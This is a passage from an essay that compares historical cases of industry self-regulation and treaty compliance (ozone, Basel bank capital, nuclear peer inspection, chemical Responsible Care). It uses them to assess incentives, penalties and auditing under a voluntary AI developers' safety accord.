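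Members also had a reason to enforce the bans, because the bans stopped production from moving to countries without limits. Poorer countries still objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the change, which gave poorer countries another reason to join besides avoiding the penalty for staying out.

### Did the Basel Accord make banks safer or handicap foreign rivals?

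A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but more expensive to use. In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, Kapstein (1989) compares two banks that each have $100 in assets, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If the owners of both want a 50% return, the first bank must earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. But a loss of $3 would bankrupt the second bank and leave the first with $2 of capital.

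In the Basel Accord of 1988, supervisors from 12 countries agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A loan to a company counted at full value, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to a rich country's government did not count. A bank with $100 million in company loans therefore needed $8 million in capital, or $4 million if it held mortgages instead.

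The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) sets out the accord's aims of making the banking system sounder and reducing inequality between competing banks. Kapstein emphasizes the first. Governments had been loosening their rules to help their own banks win international business. As they learned more about the risks they shared, they were able to agree on a common standard under American and British leadership.

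Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politics was the real cause of the international agreement on bank capital. After Latin American countries failed to repay their debts in the early 1980s, the International Monetary Fund asked the United States for $8.4 billion. Congress agreed but wanted American banks to hold more capital in return. The banks complained that this would help their Japanese competitors, so Congress linked stricter rules at home to an international agreement. Oatley and Nabors argue that other countries accepted one only after the United States used its power over access to financial markets. They call the result "redistributive cooperation" because it was meant to benefit some countries at the expense of others.

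These accounts are compatible. Supervisors wanted more capital because of a shared risk, and Congress wanted foreign banks to hold it too because of the banks' complaint. But if the aim was to impose costs on Japanese banks, investors did not expect it to succeed. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63% from the accord, with no significant effect on shareholders elsewhere.

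One concession may have contributed. Banks could count as capital 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned, and Japanese banks owned many. A bank that had paid $100 million for shares now worth $300 million could add $90 million to its capital. This capital shrank when Japanese share prices collapsed from 1990, so the shareholders' early gain is a poor guide to the final cost.

The accord also gave banks an incentive to work around it. A loan to a deeply indebted start-up required no more capital than one to a top-rated corporation, but earned more interest. Banks could also package their safest loans as securities and move them off their books, leaving the riskier loans behind. Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, cites a Federal Reserve estimate that these securities amounted to more than 25% of the ten largest US banks' assets. Reform was slow, partly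 because each country defended the rules that suited its own banks. An AI agreement based on one measure, such as a benchmark score or the computing power used in training, would give developers a similar incentive to work around it.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American power companies feared that another accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere, and created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, draws on more than a hundred interviews, according to a library record.

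The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other power companies, who watch the staff at work and grade the plant against a common standard. The grades are not public, but chief executives see them. The executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told the publication that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal units.

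Poor grades can also raise an operator's insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators jointly own, considers INPO's evaluations when it sets them. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's own liability insurance covers, every operator has to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

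When peer pressure fails, INPO can turn to a company's directors or the government. In 1987 regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO sent the owner severe criticism of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), INPO has twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ordered a shutdown in one case.

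Rees credits INPO with a dramatic improvement in safety, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Conditions were also unusually favourable. There were few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a power company could let engineers from another company inspect its control room without losing customers.

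That could change as new companies enter the industry. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. The commentator Devanney argues that the big power companies control the institute and don't welcome new competitors, and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium. A start-up might stay out because it is careless or because the rules suit its larger rivals.

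### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40% to 58% between 1980 and 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required its members to take part.

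Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, no one else was required to check the result, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies using the reports that US factories must file on their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and calculated how much each facility would be expected to emit, given its size and type of production. A facility that emitted more than expected had a high relative emissions score. They then measured how quickly these scores fell once Responsible Care had begun:

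| Comparison | Effect of membership on yearly improvement: companies | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Members against similar non-members** | −0.045 | −0.021 |
| **The same company or facility in and out of the programme** | −0.070 | −0.009 |

Negative figures mean slower improvement, in standard deviations a year. The figure in the first row is statistically significant, but the one in the second is not. The second comparison avoids the problem that members may differ from other companies in unmeasured ways, but it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

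The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But after 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-member companies and only about 2 among members. Companies with high emissions for their size and sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look like careful ones. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more accurately. The study did not test whether membership reduced the risk of another Bhopal.

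The programme later became stricter. By 2002 the association had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Why high compliance can be a bad sign

Every member of Responsible Care could comply without polluting less than it had planned to. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments may likewise obey treaties because they sign ones that require little. They were responding to scholars who had observed that governments usually obey treaties and concluded that enforcement matters less than technical help and clear rules. Downs and colleagues judged a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it.

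An agreement that demands more of its members needs a stronger penalty because they gain more by breaking it. Suppose a company loses $100 million in goodwill when it breaks a promise. It will keep a promise to publish test results if publishing costs $20 million, but it will break a promise to delay a product if the delay costs $2 billion. Companies that know this will make only promises of the first kind, and they will keep them all.

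On this argument, the Montreal Protocol is more impressive than its compliance record suggests, because members gave up a product they would otherwise have kept making, and the treaty penalised countries that stayed out. But the treaty originally required only a 50% cut, and the ban came later. A modest first agreement can therefore be useful if members strengthen it as evidence accumulates and alternatives improve.

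### Do AI developers face similar conditions?

The circumstances that led companies to accept common rules recur, but in different combinations:

| | Gain from the rules | Penalty for staying out | Inspection | Shared losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | Expected sales of substitutes | Trade bans | Governments reported their own figures | Many consumers avoided CFC sprays |
| **Banking** | Less undercutting by foreign banks | Worse access to major markets | National supervisors | One bank's failure could spread |
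| **Nuclear power** | Fewer costly shutdowns | Insurance costs | INPO and other operators | All help pay for a major accident |
| **Chemicals in the 1990s** | Better public image | None | None | The public blamed the industry |
| **AI in December 2026** | Possible for the developers best at safety | None | Starting at some companies | Distrust and regulation |

AI developers with the best safety methods could gain from a rule that required everyone to use them, much as Du Pont expected to gain from its research. If every advanced model needed an alignment certificate, Anthropic might get one more easily than its competitors. Its support for such a rule could then be both sincere and profitable. A slowdown differs from the CFC ban because customers would have no substitute for the stronger models they had to wait for. CFCs were also a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so users had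 little reason to fight the ban, while businesses that expect better AI to cut their costs would have more reason to object to a slowdown.

#### What the White House accord lacks

The White House accord is voluntary. It imposes no penalty on developers that stay out, and a signatory that left would mainly lose goodwill. Governments and large customers could change this by buying only from developers that meet its standards. For example, a developer with a yearly profit of $2 billion would have a reason to spend $500 million a year meeting the standards if those customers provided more than a quarter of its profit.

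Two of the signatories, Nvidia and Google, could apply more pressure by refusing to supply chips or computing power to careless developers. But a joint refusal might be an illegal boycott unless the government required it. US export controls already deny chips to Chinese developers, but they give a Chinese company no reason to adopt better safeguards, because doing so wouldn't exempt it. Even a well-designed penalty would be harder to enforce than the CFC trade bans, because a customs officer can inspect a refrigerator but can't easily tell which open-weight model a company is running.

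The accord provides for inspection by outside auditors. AI developers can't use competitors as inspectors, as INPO does, because a visiting engineer could learn how to build a better model. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid that problem. But to put the same pressure on chief executives as INPO does, the auditors would have to apply one standard and show each signatory how it compared with the others.

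By Downs and colleagues' test, the accord requires more of some companies than others. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so their compliance will reveal little. An outside audit would be a bigger change for xAI, which was slow to report on the safety of Grok 4. The accord does not require any signatory to delay a product.

AI developers also face a weaker threat of government action than companies in the stronger cases, ozone and nuclear power. Du Pont faced strict American regulation, and a nuclear operator that ignores INPO may face action by the NRC. California and the European Union have laws on advanced AI, but the US federal government chose a voluntary accord.

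Developers share a reputation, which gives them a reason to sign the accord. The same motive led the chemical industry to set up a programme whose members improved no faster than non-members. King and Lenox could discover this only because the law made both groups report the same emissions. AI has no equivalent public record. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state's yearly summaries will not name the companies. To tell whether the accord has made its members safer, outsiders will need comparable figures for each developer, including those that did not sign.
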